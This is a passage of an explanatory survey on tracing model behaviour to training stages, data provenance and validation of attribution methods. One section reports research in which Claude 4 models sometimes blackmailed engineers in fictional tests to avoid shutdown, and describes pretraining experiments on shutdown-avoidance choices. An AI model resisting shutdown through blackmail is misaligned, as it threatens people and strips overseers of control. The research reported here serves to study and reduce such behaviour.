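The sum in step 4 also introduces an error. In the earlier two-update run, skipping both updates changes the weight by 2.5, but the propagated effects of 0.5 and 1.5 add up to only 2, because the 0.5 was calculated with the second update still in place. When a stage is one unbroken block, a developer can avoid this error by subtracting the state at its start from the state at its end and carrying that difference forward.

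### Tests against retraining

Zhang and colleagues first tested the score on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained one on 100 images in which the only 4 appeared at step 30. The update at that step had the highest score for recognizing the same image, and it also helped with other 4s. It slightly worsened recognition of a 9, which looks similar, and had almost no effect on a 2.

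In another run, they shifted the labels in five consecutive batches, so that a 0 became a 1, a 1 became a 2 and so on. Those batches received clearly negative scores. They trained a third network on upright digits, then on digits rotated by 45 degrees, then on digits rotated by 90. Each stage had its largest effect on test digits at the same angle. Training at 45 degrees also helped somewhat with the other two angles, but training at 90 degrees helped little with upright digits.

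They then retrained without the stage in question and compared the results with their estimates. The baseline was DVEmb, which Wang, Song and colleagues published in 2025 for following single examples through training with plain SGD. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a stage score by adding up the scores of the examples in each stage. On the digits the two methods were almost equal, with average correlations of 0.946 for the AA-Score and 0.942 for DVEmb, but the gap was larger on harder tasks.

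| Task | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair in photographs (CelebA) | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The CivilComments stages used comments that mentioned "Christian", "black" and "male" in turn, and the X-ray stages used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The AA-Score did better in eight of the nine comparisons. However, each correlation is calculated across test examples for one stage. It shows that the method can identify which examples a stage helped most, but not whether it can identify which of two stages had the larger effect. If all the scores for one stage were ten times too large, the correlation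 would be the same.

Another test was closer to how a developer might use the method. The researchers divided a CelebA training run into ten stages and scored each by how much it taught the model to use gender as a clue to hair colour. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-probability of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

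The score became less useful when the cause was spread across batches. In an image classifier with a planted backdoor, batches made up entirely of poisoned images stood out. When the researchers mixed poisoned images into every batch, no clean batches remained for the scores to distinguish from poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring single examples in such cases.

### Why pretraining is hard to blame

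The approximation gets worse as the real run and the imagined one drift apart. For a version of the estimator that adds up the changes inside the stage without propagating them, Zhang and colleagues prove that

error ≤ (C·D²/2)·exp(2·η·Λ·R)

D is the total size of the changes made during the stage, and R is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures how quickly small differences can grow, and C depends mainly on how fast the loss curvature changes. If η·Λ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that begins 1,000 updates before the end of training and about 485 million for one that begins 10,000 updates before the end.

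The bound gives the maximum error, and the true error may be far smaller. On the X-rays, in fact, the last stage had the lowest correlation. But pretraining begins at the first update and usually moves the weights furthest, so it does badly on both D and R. A low estimated score for pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a fault began later.

Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of large language models. In the timing tests, the largest language model had 410 million weights, and the calculation covered only an adapter with 788,000 weights. The formula assumes SGD with momentum, so applying it to models trained with AdamW introduces the optimizer error that Deng and colleagues measured. If reinforcement learning follows the skipped stage, the calculation reuses the recorded rollouts, although a model trained without that stage would have generated different ones.

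Even a perfect estimate of pretraining's effect would be of limited use. A model trained only on fine-tuning dialogues could hardly produce a sentence, so almost all of the current model's output would count as an effect of pretraining. Developers usually want to know which part of pretraining mattered, either which data or which period of training.

### Phases within a stage

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, define stages as phases of learning, which can begin and end in the middle of pretraining without any change in the data. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found such phases in more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. As training went on, the models' predictions came to match the statistics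 of longer word sequences.

Lee and colleagues measure influence at a checkpoint by sampling many weight settings close to it. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together across these settings, emphasising one example more in training should help the model with the other, whereas it should hurt if one loss rises as the other falls. This method works at any point in training and needs no inverse Hessian.

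While a model is passing from one phase to the next, some of the sampled settings belong to the old phase and the rest to the new one. If π is the share in the old phase, the difference between the phases adds

π·(1 − π)·a·b

to the covariance of the two losses, where a and b are the gaps in average loss between the phases for each example. The factor π·(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the change and about 0.01 when 99 per cent of the settings are in one phase. Influence can therefore peak during the change. If the new phase improves one example and worsens the other, a and b have opposite signs, and the influence can turn from helpful to harmful.

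This happened in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The "dog" example helped it learn about sparrows during the first phase, since both are animals, and hindered it during the second, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses over time gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the greatest effect when its measured influence was at its peak.

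Similar changes appeared in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning from one type of bracket, opening or closing, helped the model learn about the other, but this began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart.

Timing also mattered in an experiment on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 million weights several times from the same starting point, with the same data order. In each run, they quadrupled the loss on repeated patterns for a different 500-step period. This delayed or disrupted the skill when done at the start and changed little around step 2,000. From about step 4,000, it sped up learning, and the skill formed by about step 5,000 instead of 7,000. This is good causal evidence for one skill in a very small model, though there was only one run for each period.

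If a training example lowers the loss by 3 in one phase and raises it by 2 in another, its net effect is to lower the loss by 1. A trajectory method that sums over the whole run can estimate this total correctly without revealing either of the larger effects. The separate effects are more useful to a developer deciding when to introduce a kind of data.

### Traits from pretraining and from later stages

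The best evidence about the effect of pretraining content comes from changing part of it and keeping the later stages the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. They removed most of this text for one model. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They tested each model on scenarios where it had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

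| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Mostly removed | 31% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose pretraining data included stories of aligned AI. The difference therefore came from pretraining and survived the later stages.

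The model with stories of misaligned AI was the worst of the four before post-training but ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A developer who had tested only the base models would have predicted the wrong order after post-training.

Adding stories of aligned AI only in the last 1 per cent of base training was nearly as effective as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as many stories. After post-training, 15.2 per cent of choices were misaligned with the late stories, compared with 13.2 per cent when the stories ran throughout. But each model was trained only once, the test used simple two-way choices, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning.

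*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of training led Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models to sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalized badly, or safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

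They now think the third is largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was drawing on AI characters in general. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and reinforcement learning did not undo such gains. That reduction is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from than the experiment by Tice and colleagues, because new documents can correct a behaviour whatever caused it, and nobody retrained Claude without the suspected science fiction.

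The evidence for a gap in safety training is more direct. Most of that training was ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail tests let the model use tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to the safety exercises, misaligned behaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. No attribution method could have scored the missing data, because it was never in the training run.

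## Following a training example back through data preparation

The methods so far trace a behaviour to something in the training run and take the data as given, but a fault can enter before training begins. Suppose an influence method traces a wrong drug dose to a page that gives it as 50 milligrams. The original page may have said 5.0, and a cleaning script may have deleted the decimal point. Removing the page would fix that answer but leave every other damaged number in place. To find the script, the developer needs the page's provenance.

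### Datasets, rows and values

Coarse provenance records which datasets each operation used and produced. Missier and Torlone (2024), in *From why-provenance to why+provenance*, express these records in PROV, a standard format from the web standards body W3C. For example, if operation A used dataset D and generated dataset D′, then D′ derives from D. Each operation needs a few entries, however large the data.

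Common tools at this level include MLflow and DVC, which track versions of datasets, code and models, and MLflow2PROV, which turns MLflow's logs and the history of code changes into a PROV graph. A developer can use them to look up which version of the data trained a model. As Nautival (2026) points out in *Traceprop*, they don't show which rows of that data influenced a prediction.

Fine provenance records which input rows and values produced a particular output row or value. Database researchers distinguish three kinds. Suppose one table lists people's ID numbers, birth dates and genders, another lists ID numbers and names, and a script joins them into rows such as "20, 1994-03-08, M, Alice".

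- Why-provenance is the smallest set of input rows sufficient to produce the output row. Here it is the two rows with ID 20, one from each table.
- How-provenance is a formula for how the inputs combined. If a and b are the two rows, the formula is a·b, because the join needs both.
- Where-provenance is the place a value was copied from. For "Alice", it is one cell in the table of names.

*Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces these ideas to Buneman and colleagues, and the formulas to Green and colleagues. The formulas suit duplicated data. If a script merges two identical pages, A and B, the how-provenance of the merged page is A + B, where the plus sign means that either page would have been enough. Leave-one-out scores of zero for both pages would hide this.

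### The cost of finer records

In *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (2023), Chapman, Lauro and colleagues record an entry for every value that an operation creates, changes or deletes. They tested this on a pipeline that prepares census data for a model that predicts income. One of its five operations was one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with a column of zeros and ones for each category. This added 90 columns to 32,561 rows, creating about 2.9 million entries. The provenance of the whole pipeline took up 1.04 GB on disk.

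TensProv, the system Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025) describe in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, stores much less. It links each output row to its input rows and adds one short note per operation about the columns. If an operation drops the third of five columns, the note is 11011. The third 1 is in position 4, so the third output column came from the fourth input column. TensProv can therefore work out a value's origin on request instead of storing it. The table compares the memory the two methods needed for three pipelines.

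| Pipeline | Rows | Columns before and after | Entry for every value | Row links and column notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 21, 60 | 187 MB | 0.36 MB |
| Compas (reoffending) | 7,214 | 53, 8 | 219 MB | 3.5 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 15, 104 | 4,012 MB | 10.4 MB |

Neither method handles every operation well. When a script fills in a missing age with the median, the new value depends on the ages in other rows, but TensProv links it only to its own row. Chapman and colleagues' software records too many links, treating every value in the filled column as derived from every original value in that column. It compares the table before and after each operation, and that comparison doesn't show which original values affected each new one.

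### From a prediction to a missing age

Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, join influence and provenance into a single trace. If h(x) is the model's prediction for input x, I returns the most influential training examples, and prov returns the provenance of one example, then

explanation(x) = {prov(d) : d ∈ I(h(x))}

Starting with influence is logical and also saves work, because the developer then has to look up the provenance of only a few rows.

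They demonstrated this on the Titanic passenger list, with a small neural network that predicts who survived. The preparation script had three steps:

1. Drop columns such as name, ticket and cabin.
2. Fill in missing ages with the median age, and missing ports of embarkation with the most common port.
3. One-hot encode class, sex and port.

For passenger 436, a 14-year-old girl who survived, TracIn ranked passengers 234, 775 and 262 as the most influential training examples. The researchers looked up passenger 234 in PROLIT, their provenance system. PROLIT uses a language model to split a Python script into separate operations, runs the script, and records in a graph what each operation did to the data. Users can ask about the graph in ordinary language. To save space, PROLIT can keep only a few sample rows per operation, or only the columns.

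The record for passenger 234 had changed twice. Her age was missing in the raw data and the script had filled it in with the median, and then it had encoded her sex as two columns. The most influential example therefore contained an age that nobody had ever recorded. She was travelling with several relatives and may well have been a child, in which case the median of all passengers would have described her badly. (The diagram in the paper gives the filled-in age as 5, which is far too low for that median, so it is better read as an illustration than as output from the script.)

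The trace shows where a doubtful value came from, but not whether it affected the prediction. Passenger 234 might have been influential because of her sex or class rather than her age. Missier and colleagues did not test the influence ranking, and if it is wrong, PROLIT will accurately trace the history of an irrelevant row. A direct test would be to fill in the ages differently, retrain, and see whether the prediction for passenger 436 changes.

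### A faulty line of code

In *PROXAI*, Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) reran the pipeline after a repair. PROXAI is a debugging system that builds on the work on PROLIT. In their example, a developer prepares census data with 14 transformations and trains a simple neural network to predict income. The network gets 99.8 per cent of the training examples right but only 30.75 per cent of the test examples.

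The developer first runs SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the input columns rather than the training examples. On average over the test set, the "relationship" column, which describes a person's place in the household, receives far more credit than any other. The developer selects that column in the provenance graph and asks for the code that encoded it. The code should have converted the relationship column into numbers, but it instead converted the "label" column, which holds the answers the network is supposed to predict.

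During training, the network could therefore read the answer from one of its inputs. With two possible answers, a test score of 30.75 per cent is worse than guessing, so the column probably meant something different in the test data. After the developer corrected the line, test accuracy rose to 82.54 per cent.

This is good evidence about the cause, because the developer changed one line and reran everything else. The trace started from a coarse signal, a column, and needed no influential training examples. PROXAI can also start from influence functions or TracIn, but a ranking of rows would have been less useful here. The faulty operation worked on a column and affected every row, so no single row would have stood out.

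Lazzaro and colleagues argue that provenance graphs are too large and complex to search without such an entry point. Their example is too simple to show how much the system helps, since a developer could have read through its 14 transformations by hand. The argument is more persuasive for the earlier census pipeline, with its 3.9 million entries.

### Proving that a model used an example

A provenance log is also only as reliable as the people who keep it. After a complaint, a developer could delete the entries for one person's data. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that makes such changes detectable. For each example, it logs a disguised identifier, whether the example was for training or testing, and when the training run used it. At selected checkpoints, it also logs TracInCP scores.

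FG-Trac protects the log with a Merkle tree. The software computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. To check one entry among a million, an auditor needs about 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

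Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image classifier and on a model that diagnoses autism or ADHD from brain scans and personal data.

| Data | Time per epoch without FG-Trac | Time per epoch with FG-Trac | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60,000 images) | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE (871 people) | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1,072 MB |
| ADHD-200 (582 people) | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 479 MB |

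Accuracy hardly changed, and every recomputed root matched the published one. The slowdown was under 2 per cent for the image classifier, but the medical model took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long per epoch.

A matching root proves that nobody has altered the log since the operator published the root, but the log may already have been incomplete or false at that point. Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass or suppress logging. A verified entry is therefore fairly good evidence that a training run used someone's data, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it did not.

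Verification does not make the influence scores more accurate. For one participant in the ADHD data, the log gives a positive influence on 22 other people, a negative influence on 36, and a net score of about 7,487. An auditor can confirm that the software originally produced these numbers, but they are still estimates from a version of TracInCP that leaves out the learning rate and so gives every checkpoint equal weight. The researchers checked that a picture of a deer had positive scores for other deer (8.85 to 12.14) and slightly negative ones for frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). This pattern is plausible, but the check did not compare the scores with the results of retraining. Even if the log proves that a model was trained on a page in every epoch, the page may have made no difference, as with the two identical pages.

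### Gradients and source files together

Traceprop, which Nautival released in September 2026, attaches provenance to the data that attribution methods use. During training, it saves a compressed gradient for each example, along with the curvature statistics needed for a K-FAC influence score. With each gradient it can store the source file, the row numbers and the operations applied to those rows. These records are stored outside the model, unlike the source tags that DebugLM trains a model to produce.

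Saving the gradients and statistics during LoRA fine-tuning of Pythia-1B added 2.6 per cent to the training time, compared with 10.7 per cent for the best configuration of LogIX, an existing library. For Pythia-6.9B, the increases were 11.3 and 27.0 per cent. The two models ran at different numerical precision, so model size may not be the only reason for the larger increases.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Nautival could do the hundreds of retraining runs only for a very small language model, where Traceprop and LogIX had almost the same LDS, 0.641 and 0.639. On Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method scored above 0.07. Nautival's explanation is that the pretrained model could already do much of the task, so few individual fine-tuning examples mattered. In a search for mislabelled examples, the simplest influence score did exactly as well as the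 size of the gradient. This score is the dot product of an example's gradient with itself, which is the gradient's size squared, so both measures rank the examples in the same order.

Nautival tested the source records separately, on financial and criminal-justice tables. The method adds up influence by source and ranks the sources. On three of four datasets, its top-ranked source was correct more often than that of a simpler method based on gradient size, by 4 to 16 percentage points. It did about 2 points worse on the fourth, a single survey table that Nautival had divided into sources afterwards. The other three combined data from several places. The method also requires knowing in advance which columns came from which source. That makes it useful for a bank that merges credit records, but ordinary text has no such columns.

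### Where the trail breaks in text

For language models, many operations on text break the link between their inputs and outputs, which is a greater obstacle than the volume of records. Chapman and colleagues' census records took about 270 bytes per entry. At that rate, one entry for each of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 would take about 860 GB per operation, which a developer could afford. One entry for each of its 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 PB.

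Deduplication keeps one copy of a page and deletes the rest. If the log contains only the surviving copy, the example can be traced only to the website that copy came from, even if another site published the text first. Deleting the surviving copy from the finished training set removes the text, but deleting it from the raw data and rerunning the pipeline does not, because the script will keep another copy instead. The same page can therefore have a large effect as a training example and none as a raw document. A filter that keeps the best-scoring tenth of all pages causes a milder version of this problem, since removing one page lets in the page with the next-best score.

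Filters also don't record why they remove each item. Missier and Torlone separate three questions: which operations ran, which items each one changed, and why it changed those items. Software can determine the first two by comparing the data before and after, but the third is harder. One pruning method they discuss converts every item into an embedding, groups similar items into clusters, and removes those that lie close to others. The reason for a single deletion then depends on the embedding model, the clusters and the item's neighbours. They conclude that the operation itself has to help produce the record. For a text filter, this would mean saving each page's score and the threshold as the filter runs.

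Rewriting a passage removes the shared words that a search would need to match it to its source. Synthetic generation makes tracing harder still. When a language model writes a practice question from a web page, a good log can record the page, the prompt and the model version, but the question may also contain facts or errors that the model learned in its own training. Tracing those requires attribution on this second model, and they can't be traced further if the model is available only through its answers.

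Researchers can reconstruct some links between whole datasets from documentation. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) began with 83 widely used post-training datasets. Language-model agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts for each one, listed the datasets it was built from, and then did the same for those. The software discarded any link whose supposed source was newer than the dataset derived from it, and people checked the uncertain cases. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links.

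The graph showed that some training datasets had inherited test questions from other datasets. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems for testing models. Two training datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, included it directly and contained 79 and 58 per cent of its problems, respectively. A third, Caco-1.3M, drew on both and inherited 38 per cent, although its creators had not added Omni-MATH themselves. An influence method might correctly trace a model's good score to examples in Caco-1.3M, but finding out how the test problems got there would require the links between datasets.

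The researchers also found that 46 per cent of another dataset, open-instruct-v1, was redundant, because the same source had entered it by more than one route. Such copies push leave-one-out scores towards zero.

Unlike a text search, a documented link still works after an example has been rewritten. But it only connects datasets, so it can't show which earlier problem a given problem in Caco-1.3M came from. It also depends on what people chose to write down. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which describes a similar system, lists informal and inconsistent documentation as a major difficulty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators left out or concealed.

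## Testing whether a trace is right

Retraining a model without a page is the direct way to find out whether that page affected the model's behaviour. A provenance log can show that the page was in the training data, and an influence score can rank it first, but neither tests the effect of removing it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining as the gold standard for judging attribution methods, since the purpose of those methods is to guide changes to the data.

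### Removal and retraining

A removal test has four steps:

1. Score every training example for its effect on the behaviour, and rank the examples.
2. Remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and measure the behaviour again.
3. Retrain without the same number of randomly chosen examples, and repeat this with several random choices.
4. Compare the two changes in behaviour.

The random removals serve as a baseline, because losing any data can change a model. If the loss on an answer rises by 0.05 without the 200 top-ranked examples and by 0.04 without 200 random ones, the ranking is little better than random selection at identifying the examples that affect that answer.

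*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical test on GPT-2. The researchers added up each training block's influence on 50 validation texts, then removed the top 50 blocks, the top 100, and so on up to 300. For comparison, they also removed blocks in random order, using a different order for each random seed. Testing several sizes shows whether the effect grows as more blocks are removed or appears only at one size.

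Quirke and colleagues ran a removal test on individually selected tokens. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, most of them related to the WMDP benchmark, and used MAGIC to score each token for its effect on the benchmark's biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the selected tokens mattered as a group, but not that every one of them mattered or that MAGIC ranked them correctly.

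A negative result is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be wrong or the data may still contain copies of what the tester removed, as with the two identical pages.

The retraining also has to use the original seed and data order if the question is about one deployed model, or several new seeds if it is about future models.

### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test checks only the top-ranked training examples, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks whether a method's scores predict the results of training on many subsets of the data.

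Suppose a method scores four documents, A, B, C and D, at 5, 3, 1 and 0 for their effect on a correct answer. It makes its prediction for a subset by adding the scores of the documents in it. A tester trains a model on each pair and records the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

| Training documents | Predicted score | Measured probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
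| A and B | 8 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.61 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.52 | 5 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 |

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. If d is the difference between the two ranks in each row and m is the number of subsets, then

LDS = 1 − 6·Σd² / (m·(m² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89

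A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. With a real dataset, researchers draw the subsets at random and average the LDS over many test questions. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), for example, used 50 subsets, each containing half of the training data.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS tests only sums of separate scores. Suppose a model needs document A or B, and also document C or D, to answer correctly. It succeeds if trained on A and C or on B and D, but fails if trained on A and B or on C and D. No set of separate scores can predict this, because the two successful pairs have the same total score as the two failed pairs. A low LDS can therefore result from documents working in combination rather than from errors in the method.

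Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the ordinary correlation, which behaves much like the rank correlation here:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, λ was about 3.4, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one model per subset and 0.96 with five.

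An LDS of 0.4 may therefore be close to the maximum in one experiment and poor in another. Dataset size also affects LDS. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that every method it tested did better when there were fewer training examples to score.

Vary and colleagues estimate the seed variance from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. They could reproduce the usual five-seed LDS with a fifth to a half of the retraining. They also correct a smaller bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96.

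### Cheaper tests

Even with these savings, nobody can retrain a large language model dozens of times to check an attribution method. One substitute is to plant false facts in the training data and see whether the method finds the texts that contain them. *DATE-LM* describes a test in which researchers changed, for example, "Italy" to "Canada" in some texts so that a model trained on them would repeat the error.

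They then checked the substitute by removing each method's top ten texts for each altered name and retraining the model. The retrained model repeated the planted errors less often when they removed texts chosen by attribution methods than when they removed texts chosen by simpler baselines. Quirke and colleagues' library includes synthetic facts for the same purpose, and measures how highly a method ranks the texts that imply an answer.

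Planted facts suit questions with few possible sources, but they can mislead when a model learns an answer from many kinds of text. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a test that counted only examples stating the fact would have ranked EK-FAC well below BM25, even though removing the examples EK-FAC selected did more damage.

Searching for deliberately mislabelled examples, as Pruthi and colleagues did with TracIn, is another test that takes little compute. Such substitutes need a stronger baseline than random selection, however. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports a task on which attribution scores from even untrained models beat random selection.

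A developer can also retrain only the fine-tuning stage, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. This makes hundreds of runs practical for a small model, but a developer cannot use it to test a claim about pretraining data. Published results reduce the work further. Vary and colleagues have released the outputs of 12,000 CIFAR-10 models, trained on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, so anyone can calculate the LDS of a new method on that task without training the models again.

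### Four methods on one fine-tuning task

In June 2026, Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on WikiText. They traced the loss on 50 test texts and checked the methods' predictions against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ± 0.015 |

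The gap between MAGIC and the other three methods is far too large to be due to chance. MAGIC differentiates through every update, and it predicted the results of this fine-tuning run almost perfectly. The approximations in the other methods lost most of that accuracy. Quirke and colleagues advise developers to use the method closest to full differentiation that they can feasibly run.

The comparison favours MAGIC because the retraining kept the data order and batches fixed, which is the single-model setting that MAGIC is designed for and EK-FAC is not. Vary and colleagues instead tested EK-FAC on average behaviour. They averaged its scores over ten models, compared them with retraining results averaged over five seeds, and found an LDS of 0.464. Their experiment also used different training settings, so averaging may not explain the whole difference from 0.257.

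TrackStar scores low partly because it compresses the gradients and discards the size of each text's influence. The LDS adds up scores, so these choices probably hurt TrackStar more on the LDS than they would on a test of the top ten results. The table therefore doesn't show that TrackStar is a poor search tool, or that MAGIC would do as well on a longer run.

### Following a model as it learns arithmetic

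*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on longer runs, in which models with 86 million and 152 million weights learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was filtered web text, and the rest was synthetic arithmetic from four "families" of equal token count.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | Start at 17, multiply by 2 and add 6, with each step written in the format of the test |
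| Verbal procedures | The same steps in ordinary sentences |
| Code traces | The same steps as lines of code |
| Primitive facts | Unconnected sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

The 200 test problems all required an addition followed by a multiplication, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. The training data never combined the operations in that order. The larger model could solve all 200 problems by a third of the way through training, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

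MAGIC failed over the full run of the smaller model because the derivative grew with every step backwards. At the measured rate, it takes about 20,000 steps for a value that starts at 1 to exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the run had 30,518 steps. As a result, 44.7 per cent of the 512-token training blocks had no usable score.

The researchers then limited the size of the derivative at each step. Every block now had a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from just 12 subsets, so scores unrelated to the truth would often do as well by chance. These results therefore give no good reason to trust the scores, though they don't rule out moderate accuracy. Stronger damping in the optimizer did not help, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

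MAGIC worked much better over short windows of training. The researchers started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and traced only those steps. They tested the traces for each window by removing a random 1 per cent of the blocks and retraining, 48 times in all.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
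|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Traces were less reliable over longer windows. On the smaller model, with 256 blocks per update, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that errors accumulate over later updates. With 64 blocks per update, the LDS was 0.08, but those windows also contained more updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer blocks per update from that of more updates.

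The trace in each window is of the loss on the test answers, not the number of correct answers. The largest rise in problems solved within a window was from 1 to 8. An accurate trace of 100 steps can show which blocks slightly lowered the loss, but not which blocks led the model to learn arithmetic over thousands of steps.

### Blocks that matter in only one run

The researchers next compared the scores of the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed had a similar effect, and the top 5 per cent of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would. The scores had predicted retraining accurately in their own runs, so the disagreement probably arose because different blocks mattered in different runs, not because the scores were inaccurate.

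The patterns by family did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as usual among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks, and overrepresented by a similar multiple among the most harmful 5 per cent. Web text was rare in both groups until the model had nearly mastered the skill. A block of worked examples was therefore likely to have a large effect, but its family did little to show whether it would help or harm.

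To test whether a family helped overall, the researchers deleted it, which removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks each time. They then trained from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds for each deletion.

| Blocks deleted | Average number of problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
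| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

Deleting worked examples clearly lowered the model's score, since all three runs scored zero and every run with random deletions scored at least 143, but the reason is less clear. The model may still have been able to do the arithmetic but not to set out its answer, because worked examples were the only family in the format of the test and the study's models depended heavily on format. On another set of problems, some models scored up to 99 per cent with symbols or number words but no more than 2 per cent when the same problems were in ordinary English.

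Primitive facts give better evidence that content mattered, because they shared neither the test's format nor its two-step structure. The differences for code traces and verbal procedures could be due to chance. Deleting web text raised the score, but it also increased arithmetic's share of the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent.

Ranking the four arithmetic families by how much deleting each one hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two rankings of four families would match by chance about once in 24 tries, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

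### Plausible, influential and stable traces

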